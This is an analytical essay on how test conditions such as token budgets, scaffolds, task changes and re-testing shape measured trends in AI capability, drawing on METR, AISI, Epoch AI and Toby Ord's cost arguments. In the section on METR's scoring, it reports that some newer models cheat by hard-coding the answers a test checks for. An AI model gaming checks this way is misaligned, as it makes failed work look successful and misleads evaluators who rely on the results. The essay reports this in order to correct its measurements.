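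Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks. On tasks of average difficulty, the fitted difference between the oldest and the newest model was 49 points on the Cyber CTFs and 63 points on FrontierMath. The additional tasks that newer models could solve were often harder, and harder tasks tend to take more tokens, so a fixed budget can limit newer models more. But newer models also used tokens more efficiently, which has the opposite effect. On tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest on the Cyber CTFs and about 60% as many on Terminal-Bench. With a tight budget, an older model may run out of tokens on a task that a newer one finishes, which makes the trend look steeper than it would with ample budgets.

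METR's note on metrics cites evidence that new models solve tasks that earlier ones could hardly have solved at any budget. This suggests that progress isn't only a matter of efficiency, since efficiency gains alone would just shift the previous model's curve towards smaller budgets. Averages also hide some declines on individual tasks. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

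How a model uses its extra tokens matters as much as how many it gets. McFadyen and colleagues compared pass@1 for one long run with pass@10 for ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gain was six points on Terminal-Bench and three points on each of the other two benchmarks.

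On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting compute across short runs (correlations between −0.33 and −0.73). On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Allowing several submissions within a run raised scores by 6 to 17 points, and on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench that gain also tended to be smaller for newer models. Each correlation rests on only six models, so any one of them could be due to chance. Together, they suggest that using extra compute for longer runs steepens the trend on some benchmarks, while using it for extra attempts flattens the trend.

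### Cybersecurity tasks

The evidence that newer models benefit more from large budgets is strongest for cybersecurity. In March 2026 AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, a company that runs its own cybersecurity tests of AI models. Each organization gave some of its private tasks to models released before November 2025 and to models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both compressed long records in some way.

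Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but the older ones gained less, while the newer ones kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times those typical in the field. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Earlier models had usually levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure, so extra tokens mostly prolonged failed attempts.

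Two organizations found the same pattern on separate sets of tasks, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test. AISI used the same type of scaffold for old and new models, so the difference probably comes from the models. But it cautioned that it could not precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, and that its samples were too small to give exact success rates.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), another AISI study, measures the effects of both better models and larger token budgets on longer exercises. It compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, mainly on a 32-step network exercise. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance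 by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The 59% must be relative to performance at 10 million tokens, because a gain of 59 percentage points would be 19 steps, and the best single run in the study completed only 22. On a second exercise, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, even the latest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

On the network exercise, 18 months of new models multiplied the average number of steps by 5.8, while ten times as many tokens multiplied it by at most 1.6. As a rough upper limit on the distortion, suppose GPT-4o gained nothing from the larger budget and Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%. The average would then have risen from 1.7 steps to 15.6, which is 3.2 doublings instead of 2.5, and the trend would be about a quarter steeper. Steps differ in difficulty, so this is only a guide to the size of the effect.

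AISI later found a larger effect on the short Cyber CTFs. It calculated each model's 80% time horizon at several token budgets, counting only what the model solved within the budget. It then drew trend lines through the past year's frontier models. The line for 50 million tokens was about 60% steeper than the line for 2.5 million, the cap AISI had used for its earlier estimates of cyber time horizons.

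A 60% steeper slope means the horizon doubles 1.6 times as often, so the doubling time falls by about 38%. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller. It lists GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 among the models tested.

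AISI's other figures allow a rough check. At the current frontier, the estimated horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, a difference of 2.8 doublings. If the horizon at the smaller budget doubles every 79 days, the middle of The Decoder's range, it doubles 4.6 times a year. With a 60% steeper trend, the horizon at the larger budget would double 7.4 times a year, or 2.8 times more. The whole difference would then have arisen within a year, so a year earlier the larger budget would have made almost no difference.

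The difference may not have widened steadily, though. AISI also reports that the larger budget raised one recent frontier model's horizon from 40 minutes to 4 hours, or 2.6 doublings. If this model came out before the current frontier models, as its shorter horizons suggest, the difference barely grew between them. From that model to the current ones, the horizon tripled at the smaller budget and rose 3.5-fold at the larger one, so the trend at the larger budget is only 14% steeper. This would fit the Irregular study, in which long budgets began to help around November 2025. A one-time improvement in how models use long runs would steepen a one-year trend line and then stop affecting it. But across the ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on the Cyber CTFs, the rate at which models gained from extra tokens rose almost in step with release date, which suggests a more gradual change.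 AISI's rounded numbers are too imprecise to distinguish a one-time improvement from a gradual one.

The longest time horizons estimated at 50 million tokens are also harder to trust. METR's note on metrics quotes another post in which AISI explains that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate. When a model fails very few tasks, its horizon depends heavily on those few failures.

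### Where METR's curves level off

METR tries to give each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off, then reports the time horizon at that point. In the models METR has examined up to late 2025, the token budgets mostly didn't hold down success rates. If they did for recent models, the AISI results would be a serious problem for METR's trend.

METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, 32 million tokens per attempt. This was METR's highest budget until then, chosen partly because the connection to this model made the scaffold use more tokens for each action. The model kept improving as it used more tokens, but only modestly after the first 5 million. METR plotted performance against tokens for several models and concluded that none was likely to benefit from a higher budget. It warned against comparing token counts between models, because the scaffolds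 and connections use tokens differently.

In METR's comparison of commercial scaffolds, performance also mostly plateaued within the token budgets of 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Only Opus 4.5 in Claude Code lacked a clear plateau, and quadrupling its budget barely changed the preliminary result. In preliminary tests with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a simple scaffold with compaction seemed to do worse than METR's standard scaffold, though METR had spent much less time refining the simple one.

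The kind of task explains part of the difference between METR's findings and AISI's. SWE-bench Pro scores were also nearly flat at the usual budget, and AISI noted that METR's results suggested the gains from very large budgets might not extend to all software tasks. But scores on Terminal-Bench, which also tests software tasks, were still rising at 10 million tokens. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work.

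Longer tasks also need more tokens. For 211 METR tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens that any agent needed against the time the task takes a skilled human. The points follow a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. At an exponent of 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. (AISI also says that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens and an hour-long one millions, which is a steeper rise than these exponents give.) AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no complete success.

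This suggests when METR's token budgets might begin to limit the time horizons it measures. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes and needed about 5 million tokens to reach most of its potential. A horizon of 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable, is six times as long. Measuring it would take between 17 and 30 million tokens, depending on the exponent, if models don't become more efficient. The upper figure is close to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's budget of 32 million, so a budget that was ample for models from 2025 could be too small for their successors. METR's routine check of the token budget should prevent this, as long as METR raises the budget when the check fails.

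### What a cap does to the slope

A test-time compute budget that limits a model's performance adds to the elicitation gap, so the budget's effect on a measured trend depends on how much it limits one generation compared with the next.

In this example, two models are released a year apart. The newer one has AISI's figures for the current frontier, a horizon of 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The older one is hypothetical, with horizons of 10 and 20 minutes at the same budgets.

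| Budget for the older model | Budget for the newer model | Horizon, older to newer | Doublings in the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 minutes to 2 hours | 3.6 | 102 days |
| 50 million | 50 million | 20 minutes to 14 hours | 5.4 | 68 days |
| 2.5 million | 50 million | 10 minutes to 14 hours | 6.4 | 57 days |

When both models have the low cap, the trend omits a third of the doublings, because the cap reduces the newer model's measured capability far more than the older model's. When the tester raises the cap only for the newer model, the trend includes an extra doubling that the older model could have shown a year earlier. Both errors can occur even when each measurement is correct.

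Giving a newer model more tokens is harmless if the older model's curve had already levelled off under its own cap. In the example, the last two rows would be identical if the older model stayed at 10 minutes with 50 million tokens. A tester who has kept the curves from old evaluations can tell which models need re-running, which is the main advantage of METR's approach over a single cap for every model. But this works only if scores plateau. If they keep rising with the logarithm of the budget, as in AISI's cyber studies, there is no best reachable score to compare with, and any gap can be measured only against some larger budget.

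As models improve, a token budget can limit their scores more at first and then less. On The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early, where more tokens couldn't help, while Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, levelled off after completing most of the exercise. The three models released between those two were still gaining at the limit. On a fixed set of tasks, a cap therefore understates progress while models go from getting stuck early to still gaining at the limit. It overstates progress later, when models start to finish the tasks within the budget and their scores catch up.

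In 2025, Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath token budget tenfold from 100,000 tokens, so a chart that joins scores from before and after the change includes any gain from the extra tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the next tenfold increase raised scores by 12 points on average, but the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off sooner than the rest. How much the 2025 increase added to the trend depends on whether 100,000 tokens had been enough for earlier models.

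## Old models measured again under new conditions

Testers can measure how much a change in conditions added to a trend by retesting old models. METR did this in January 2026, when it released Time Horizon 1.1 with new tasks, new testing software and new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The re-test matters because METR had measured the models in its first series under quite different conditions.

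### METR's first series

Kwa and colleagues based their trend line on 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025. GPT-2 ran without a scaffold, and o1-preview ran in one called Duet. The other seven models up to October 2024 ran in Modular, METR's basic scaffold. The three later models, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, ran in Triframe or a variant of it. The scaffold therefore changed at almost the same time as the model generation. A data file that METR published in June 2025 lists only one scaffold for each model, so it can't show what GPT-4 would have scored in Triframe or o3 in Modular.

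The same file gives every model's time horizon and release date, so it can be used to estimate how much such differences could matter. A straight line fitted to the 12 horizons on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of 208 days, compared with METR's published 207. Fitting only the nine models released since March 2023 gives 191 days. The table shows how these doubling times would change if METR's conditions had raised or lowered some models' measured horizons by a factor of two.

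| Correction to the horizons | Doubling time since 2019 (days) | Doubling time since 2023 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 208 | 191 |
| Halve the four models tested in Duet or Triframe | 226 | 270 |
| Halve o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 215 | 201 |
| Halve GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 197 | not affected |
| Double GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 236 | not affected |

Scaffold differences are the largest concern for the trend since 2023. If Triframe and Duet doubled the time horizons of the models that ran in them, but would not have helped older models, the corrected doubling time would be 270 days instead of 191. The actual gain was probably smaller, since scaffold comparisons on recent models usually find less than a doubling.

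The extra engineer-weeks that METR spent on o1 (labeled "o1_elicited" in its data file) and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet matter less. These models are only two of the 12 points, and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released close to the average date of the newer models, where a point has little leverage on the slope.

At the early end of the trend line, METR entered scores of zero for GPT-2 on the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues justify this by noting that davinci-002, a far more capable model, also solved none of those tasks, and they report that leaving the zeros out changes their results negligibly. GPT-2's horizon is about two seconds whether or not the zeros are included, with a 95% interval from a tenth of a second to eight seconds.

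OpenAI had already withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in their place and plotted them at the originals' release dates. OpenAI advertises the replacements as performing equivalently. If they were better than the originals, the true trend is steeper than the published one, as the fourth row of the table shows.

GPT-3.5's point is weak for a separate reason. Its 36-second horizon falls between METR's tiny tasks, which take people up to 30 seconds, and the rest, which start at about a minute. The stand-in solved 95% of the tiny tasks and 1% of those in HCAST, METR's main collection of longer software tasks, so its horizon is read off a fitted curve in a range with almost no tasks. A scaffold that got GPT-3.5 through even a few of the longer tasks could have moved the point noticeably.

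METR also raised its token limits. In early 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2 million tokens per attempt, which it intended to be high enough not to affect the results. It gave o3 and o4-mini 16 million two months later, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million that November. Most models in the first series levelled off far below their limits, so this sixteenfold increase would probably have made little difference to their results. When METR tested six Chinese models in June 2025, it gave two of them 8 million tokens and the others 2 million. It expected only Qwen2.5-72B to benefit substantially from a larger budget, but an unreliable connection to that model kept it from trying one.

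METR's scoring has probably become stricter. Some newer models cheat, for example by hard-coding the answers that a test checks for, and METR now looks for such runs and counts them as failures. Under this rule, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting the cheating runs as successes would have raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, about half a doubling. Kwa and colleagues judged that cheating did not meaningfully affect their earlier results, so applying the current rule to older models would probably change their horizons very little. Counting cheating runs as successes for all models would make the measured trend rise faster.

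Uneven elicitation effort can distort comparisons between companies more than it distorts the long trend. METR spent roughly one workday eliciting each of the six Chinese models. It estimated a time horizon of 31 minutes for DeepSeek-R1-0528, from May 2025, a level American models had reached about seven months earlier. If weeks of elicitation, such as METR spent on o1, would have doubled that horizon, the lag would shrink to less than three months.

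### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source platform from AISI.

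Seven of the re-tested models show the pattern:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

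METR's estimates fell for the two oldest models and rose for the five newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89. Fitting a line to the seven models in the table gives a drop from 174 to 138 days, the same proportion as in METR's figure since 2023. Revising only the two GPT-4 estimates would lower the fitted doubling time to 146 days, while revising only the other five would lower it to 163. Most of the steepening therefore comes from METR's lower estimates for the two GPT-4 models, which date from 2023.

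Fithian found that AI difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, which helps explain why the estimates for GPT-4 moved so far. If a model does about as well on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, the point where its success rate crosses one half can land almost anywhere in between, and changing a few tasks can move it a long way. All four GPT-4 estimates in the table lie in that range. A better or worse scaffold could presumably have a similarly large effect.

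The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 models are also near the middle of the trend line since 2019, so lowering their estimates barely changes its slope, though it makes the line fit slightly worse.

METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and noise, and thinks these tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The choice of tasks can have effects of this size. When METR later left out the 34 of the 228 tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of five machine learning research tasks.

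None of the models changed between METR's two sets of estimates, so the difference between 165 and 131 days comes entirely from measurement. Some forecasters still read the revision as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that puts recent growth at tenfold a year, calls the faster estimates the most relevant part of the update for people who follow AI. It treats the current rate as a sign that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, may be about three years away, though it also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

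### The old and new software compared

METR changed the tasks and the software together, so it ran a separate comparison to measure the effect of the software alone. Five models attempted the old tasks on both platforms, and three of them also attempted the new tasks on both. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
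|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

On the old tasks, moving from Vivaria to Inspect cut GPT-4o's horizon by 35% and o3's by 17%, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 34%. These changes all fall within METR's usual confidence intervals, but those intervals mostly reflect which tasks are in the set, and here the tasks were the same. METR therefore used a paired test, which compares a model's two scores task by task. The difference was significant only for GPT-4o and o3. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompt, and for some reason performed slightly better with Vivaria's.

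Claude Sonnet 4.5's larger change in horizon was not significant because the paired test compares scores on all the tasks, whereas a strong model's horizon depends heavily on the few it fails. Horizons can even move in the opposite direction to scores. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could fall more steeply once it no longer had to account for stray failures on easy tasks. A platform that prevented such failures could therefore raise a model's score and lower its horizon.

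The choice of software matters for a trend if it affects older and newer models differently. Fitting a line to the five models' results on the old tasks gives a doubling time of 122 days on Vivaria and 105 on Inspect. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five by nine months, accounts for about four fifths of that difference. Using each model's better result, which is closer to what elicitation aims for, gives a doubling time of 117 days. Choosing the better of two noisy results slightly overstates every model's performance, but it doesn't obviously favor older or newer models.

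The software made much less difference on the new tasks, and METR calls the gaps very minor. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each changed by less than 3%. GPT-4o's fell from 6 minutes to 5, but METR rounded these figures to whole minutes, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 30%. Some of the gap on the old tasks may have come from chance or from tasks that METR later fixed or removed.

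These results put a rough limit on what the software could have done to the doubling time since 2023. METR had tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew it, while METR was still using Vivaria. Its 35% fall therefore has nothing to do with Inspect. The November 2023 version is the likeliest place for a software effect. If Inspect cost it as much as it cost GPT-4o, the software explains between a fifth and a half of its fall. Without that share, the line through the seven re-tested models would have a doubling time of 140 to 144 days, compared with 138. (This treats the gains and losses of the newer models as cancelling out, as they roughly do in METR's comparison.)

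The new software accounts for about 2 to 6 days of the 36-day drop in doubling time, so METR's judgment that it played a relatively small part seems right. Its effect on the trend is also smaller than the changes of up to 10% that ErnestScribbler found when allowing for uncertainty in the human times. But the effect on a single model can be large. GPT-4o lost 0.6 doublings on the old tasks, about twice as much as any recent model lost when METR corrected its curve fitting in March 2026.

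The mixture of platforms may also hide some growth. If METR had been able to run the March 2023 GPT-4 on Inspect, and its result had fallen as much as GPT-4o's did, the doubling time would have been 129 to 134 days. That steeper trend would rest on more consistent conditions but would not necessarily be more accurate. Running an old model in software that suits it less well widens its elicitation gap, and the wider gap then appears in the trend as progress. Like a locked scaffold, re-testing gives every model the same software, which may not suit them all equally well.

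### Epoch AI's new scaffold for SWE-bench Verified

METR kept the old points that it couldn't re-measure and joined them to the new ones. The research group Epoch AI instead leaves results from before February 12, 2026 out of the default chart on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. On that date, it made a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and ran what it calls key models again. It reports that performance improved significantly.

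Epoch AI's record of the upgrade doesn't name the models it ran again or give their scores before and after, so readers can't tell from it whether old or new models gained more. Epoch AI found shifts of up to 15 points when it changed only the scaffold, which suggests that the gains could have been large. If Epoch AI had plotted new scores for the re-tested models beside old scores for the rest, some of the rise in its chart would have come from the upgrade.

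The new scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, sees the result and gets a reminder of how many tokens it has left. The model can run commands and edit files with either of two tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch AI chose these tools because they belong to the two leading programming interfaces and have stayed much the same over several generations of coding models. Models trained on such tools will probably use the scaffold more easily than models from 2023 would. If so, running every model in it would put the older ones at a disadvantage and make progress look faster.

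The token limits probably have little effect on the current scores, because Epoch AI has seen models reach them only in unusual cases, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop. Each attempt can use up to 2 million newly processed tokens, plus 20 million reread from a cache at lower cost.

Conditions have not stayed identical for every model even within the new version. The day after the upgrade, Epoch AI added OpenAI's editing and command tools in the versions that suit models released after GPT-5.1. In March it changed the logic for providing them. Epoch AI says neither change should affect existing scores, because the models concerned had not yet been tested or the changes were minor. But the changes show how hard it is to keep one scaffold for years when developers change the tools their models expect.

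By contrast, Epoch AI showed that its use of a subset of the benchmark's tasks hardly affects scores. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. Leaving out those 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic also used subsets, reporting GPT-5's score on 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, has charted progress on the harder SWE-bench Pro from GPT-4o onwards. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit checked its setup by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 in Codex. GPT-5.4 scored higher in Codex than in a plain scaffold that offers only a command line. A chart based on plain-scaffold scores would therefore miss some of what the newest models can do, and it would understate the rise since GPT-4o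 unless a better scaffold would also raise GPT-4o's score.

### Models that nobody can test again

METR gives three reasons for leaving 19 of its 33 models out of the re-test. Some are no longer available to the public. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would need substantial changes to the scaffold's tool-calling system. The rest were so far behind the best models of their time that new estimates were unlikely to change the trend.

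When a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer test it with new prompts, scaffolds or token budgets. METR ran its new tasks on the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview just before OpenAI withdrew them. Open models don't have this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the parameters, so METR could in principle run Qwen2-72B in any future scaffold. But a trend based only on open models would describe a different set of developers, who have usually lagged behind the frontier.

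If testers kept the records of a model's runs, they can still adjust for some changes in conditions after the model is no longer available. They can rescore the runs under a new rule, as METR would if it counted cheating differently, or fit a new curve to the results, as METR did for all its models in March 2026. They can also calculate the model's score at a smaller token budget. But they can't find out how it would have done with a larger budget or a different scaffold, which are the changes that matter most for old models.

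METR could still run the November 2023 version of GPT-4 for the re-test, but it describes no new elicitation work on it. For each new model, METR tries scaffolds on a small set of development tasks, picks one and fixes spurious failures before the real test. A serious modern effort on a pre-2024 model would give GPT-4 the same treatment, or the engineer-weeks that METR spent on o1. The closest example is probably the 2024 work on SWE-agent, which greatly raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench. But that work came only a year after GPT-4's release, and it replaced a test in which the model could not run code at all, whereas METR's Modular scaffold already let GPT-4 use a computer.

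Kwa and colleagues at METR classified the causes of failure in 31 runs by the November 2023 GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of the GPT-4 runs and 2 of the o1 runs, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. A modern scaffold might detect such a loop and prompt the model to try something else. GPT-4 failed about 70% of its attempts at the HCAST tasks. If loops accounted for the same share of all those failures as in the sample, and breaking them turned a quarter of the looping runs into successes, GPT-4's success rate would rise by about seven points and its time horizon would become about 1.4 times as long.

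An improvement of that size for both GPT-4 versions would leave METR's six-year trend almost unchanged, because both models are near the middle of the trend line. But it would raise the doubling time for the seven re-tested models since 2023 from 138 days to about 151. If better elicitation doubled both models' horizons, the doubling time would be 168 days, close to the 174 from the old estimates.

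However, the newer models may have had just as much to gain from better scaffolds. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. A scaffold that made models check their work might therefore have helped o1 more, even though METR had already spent weeks on o1. Kwa and colleagues caution that o1's failures came on harder tasks, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. Only an experiment that gives both models the same scaffolds and puts the same amount of work into each could show which had more to gain, and outsiders can run it only while OpenAI still offers both.

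## Whether rising spending per task explains the trend

METR gives each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off, regardless of cost. The upward trend may therefore reflect higher spending as well as better models. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argued that people who extrapolate the trend rarely consider this. He estimates that over the seven years METR's chart covers, model parameters grew about 4,000-fold and tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold. Computing became far more efficient in the same period, but Ord thinks it plausible that the cost of reaching the best measured performance still grew exponentially.

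Humans also charge more for longer tasks, so rising costs per task are not a problem in themselves. If horizons and costs per task both triple each year, AI keeps costing the same fraction of human pay. Ord worries about costs growing faster than horizons. Suppose an older model can do 30-minute tasks at $1 for each hour the work would take a human, and a newer one can do four-hour tasks at $8 an hour. The horizon and the hourly cost have both doubled three times. Four more doublings of each would give a 64-hour horizon at $128 an hour, roughly what a software engineer costs. METR's line would keep rising, but it would show what is possible rather than what is practical.

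### Reading hourly costs from METR's curves

Ord asked METR for its total spending on each model, but METR explained that the totals would mislead him because it sometimes spends just enough to reach a model's plateau and sometimes many times more. He instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the time horizon that each of several models would have reached at each limit on spending per task. The chart's line for a human is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

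Ord divides the spending limit by the horizon to get an hourly cost. A model that needs a limit of $240 to reach a two-hour horizon costs $120 an hour. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1, and cheaper lines lie further left. For each model, he finds the cheapest line that touches its curve and calls the point of contact the sweet spot. Doubling the limit more than doubles the horizon up to that point, and less than doubles it beyond.

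Ord also marks a saturation point, where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is arbitrary. The saturation point is closer than the sweet spot to what METR reports.

| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost further along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
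| GPT-5 | | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same at every length |

By this reading, on tasks at the edge of its ability, o3 cost almost three times as much as a human, and the user paid that for a 50% chance of success. GPT-5 needed a spending limit of about $10 to reach 45 minutes and $240 to reach two hours, or 25 times the money for tasks 2.7 times as long.

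Ord found that models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Horizons varied across the models by a factor of about 15, and hourly costs at the sweet spot by a factor of 100. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, that unsustainable growth in test-time compute was driving part of METR's trend, and that practical use would lag increasingly far behind that trend.

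Ord's own caveats weaken this evidence considerably. The chart includes few models, and he plotted their costs against their horizons but not against their release dates. Some curves jump at the end of the budget, which makes the plateau hard to locate. METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, so Ord suspected that their true costs might be several times lower. In a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, OpenAI's models stood out less, although longer horizons still went with higher token use. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays, Ord called the result "weak evidence of a noisy trend."

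At Ord's saturation point, spending ten times as much would lengthen the horizon by at most about a quarter. Larger spending limits therefore explain little of the trend if METR ran both old and new models to their plateaus. Ord's argument is strongest as a claim that newer models reach longer horizons partly because they can use much more compute.

### Why reasoning models might cost more

Ord supports that claim with an argument about reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord argues that most of the benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought well. He finds some improvement when answer length stays fixed, but not enough to drive AI progress. If he is right, most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using more compute each time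 the model runs.

A company pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for test-time compute on every task. Once an AI costs nearly as much as a human for a task, there is little room to increase spending, and progress that depends on spending more per task would slow.

Epoch AI responds that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast, so a task that is expensive for the first model to manage it soon becomes cheap for later ones. METR's note on metrics cites evidence of this, but also evidence that reaching the frontier keeps requiring more spending.

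For a forecaster, Ord's concern is then about the delay between a model first reaching a horizon and that horizon becoming affordable. If the delay is always a year, the affordable line runs parallel to METR's, one year later. The affordable line would be flatter only if the delay grew, as Ord predicts. Detecting that growth would require cost data for many models over several years, which his chart doesn't provide.

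### Longer tasks and less economical models

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, distinguishes two reasons why spending per task might rise. Models may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or they may cost more relative to what a human would charge for the same task. Only the second kind of increase brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

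Greenblatt used invented data to draw a frontier for each model, showing the longest horizon it can reach at each budget. At first the horizon grows in proportion to the budget, as a human's does, and then the returns diminish. A more capable model is somewhat more efficient, and its horizon keeps growing in proportion to the budget up to longer tasks. The new model then costs more to run at its horizon than the old one did at its own, but that cost can be the same fraction of the human cost. Greenblatt suspected that most progress during 2025 followed this pattern. He made exceptions for advances such as those behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, some of which probably came from using far more compute relative to human cost.

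Ord replied that, at low spending, horizons on METR's curves grow even faster than Greenblatt had assumed, some as the fifth power of spending or faster. But a newer model's curve does not always lie above its predecessor's. The curves of several OpenAI models cross, and o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 at small token budgets. Even when a newer model is better at every budget, its sweet spot can cost more per hour than its predecessor's. Ord accepted that some extra spending might be harmless and some harmful, but doubted that Greenblatt had found the right way to distinguish them.

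Greenblatt answered that METR made its curves by cutting long runs short, which can understate what a model would do if given a small budget. Ord agreed that this was a good point. The objection weakens the evidence from his chart, because a model that tends to work for a long time, as GPT-5 does, would seem expensive even if it could finish cheaply when asked to.

### What successful runs cost

METR found in 2025 that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than 10% of what a human would have charged for the same task. Most of the successes behind the trend were therefore cheap, but they could still have been getting more expensive. The finding could hold even if the typical cost had risen 80-fold, from 0.1% of human pay for the oldest models to 8% for the newest. It also doesn't cover failed runs or the remaining successes (fewer than a fifth), which could come mostly from the newest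 models.

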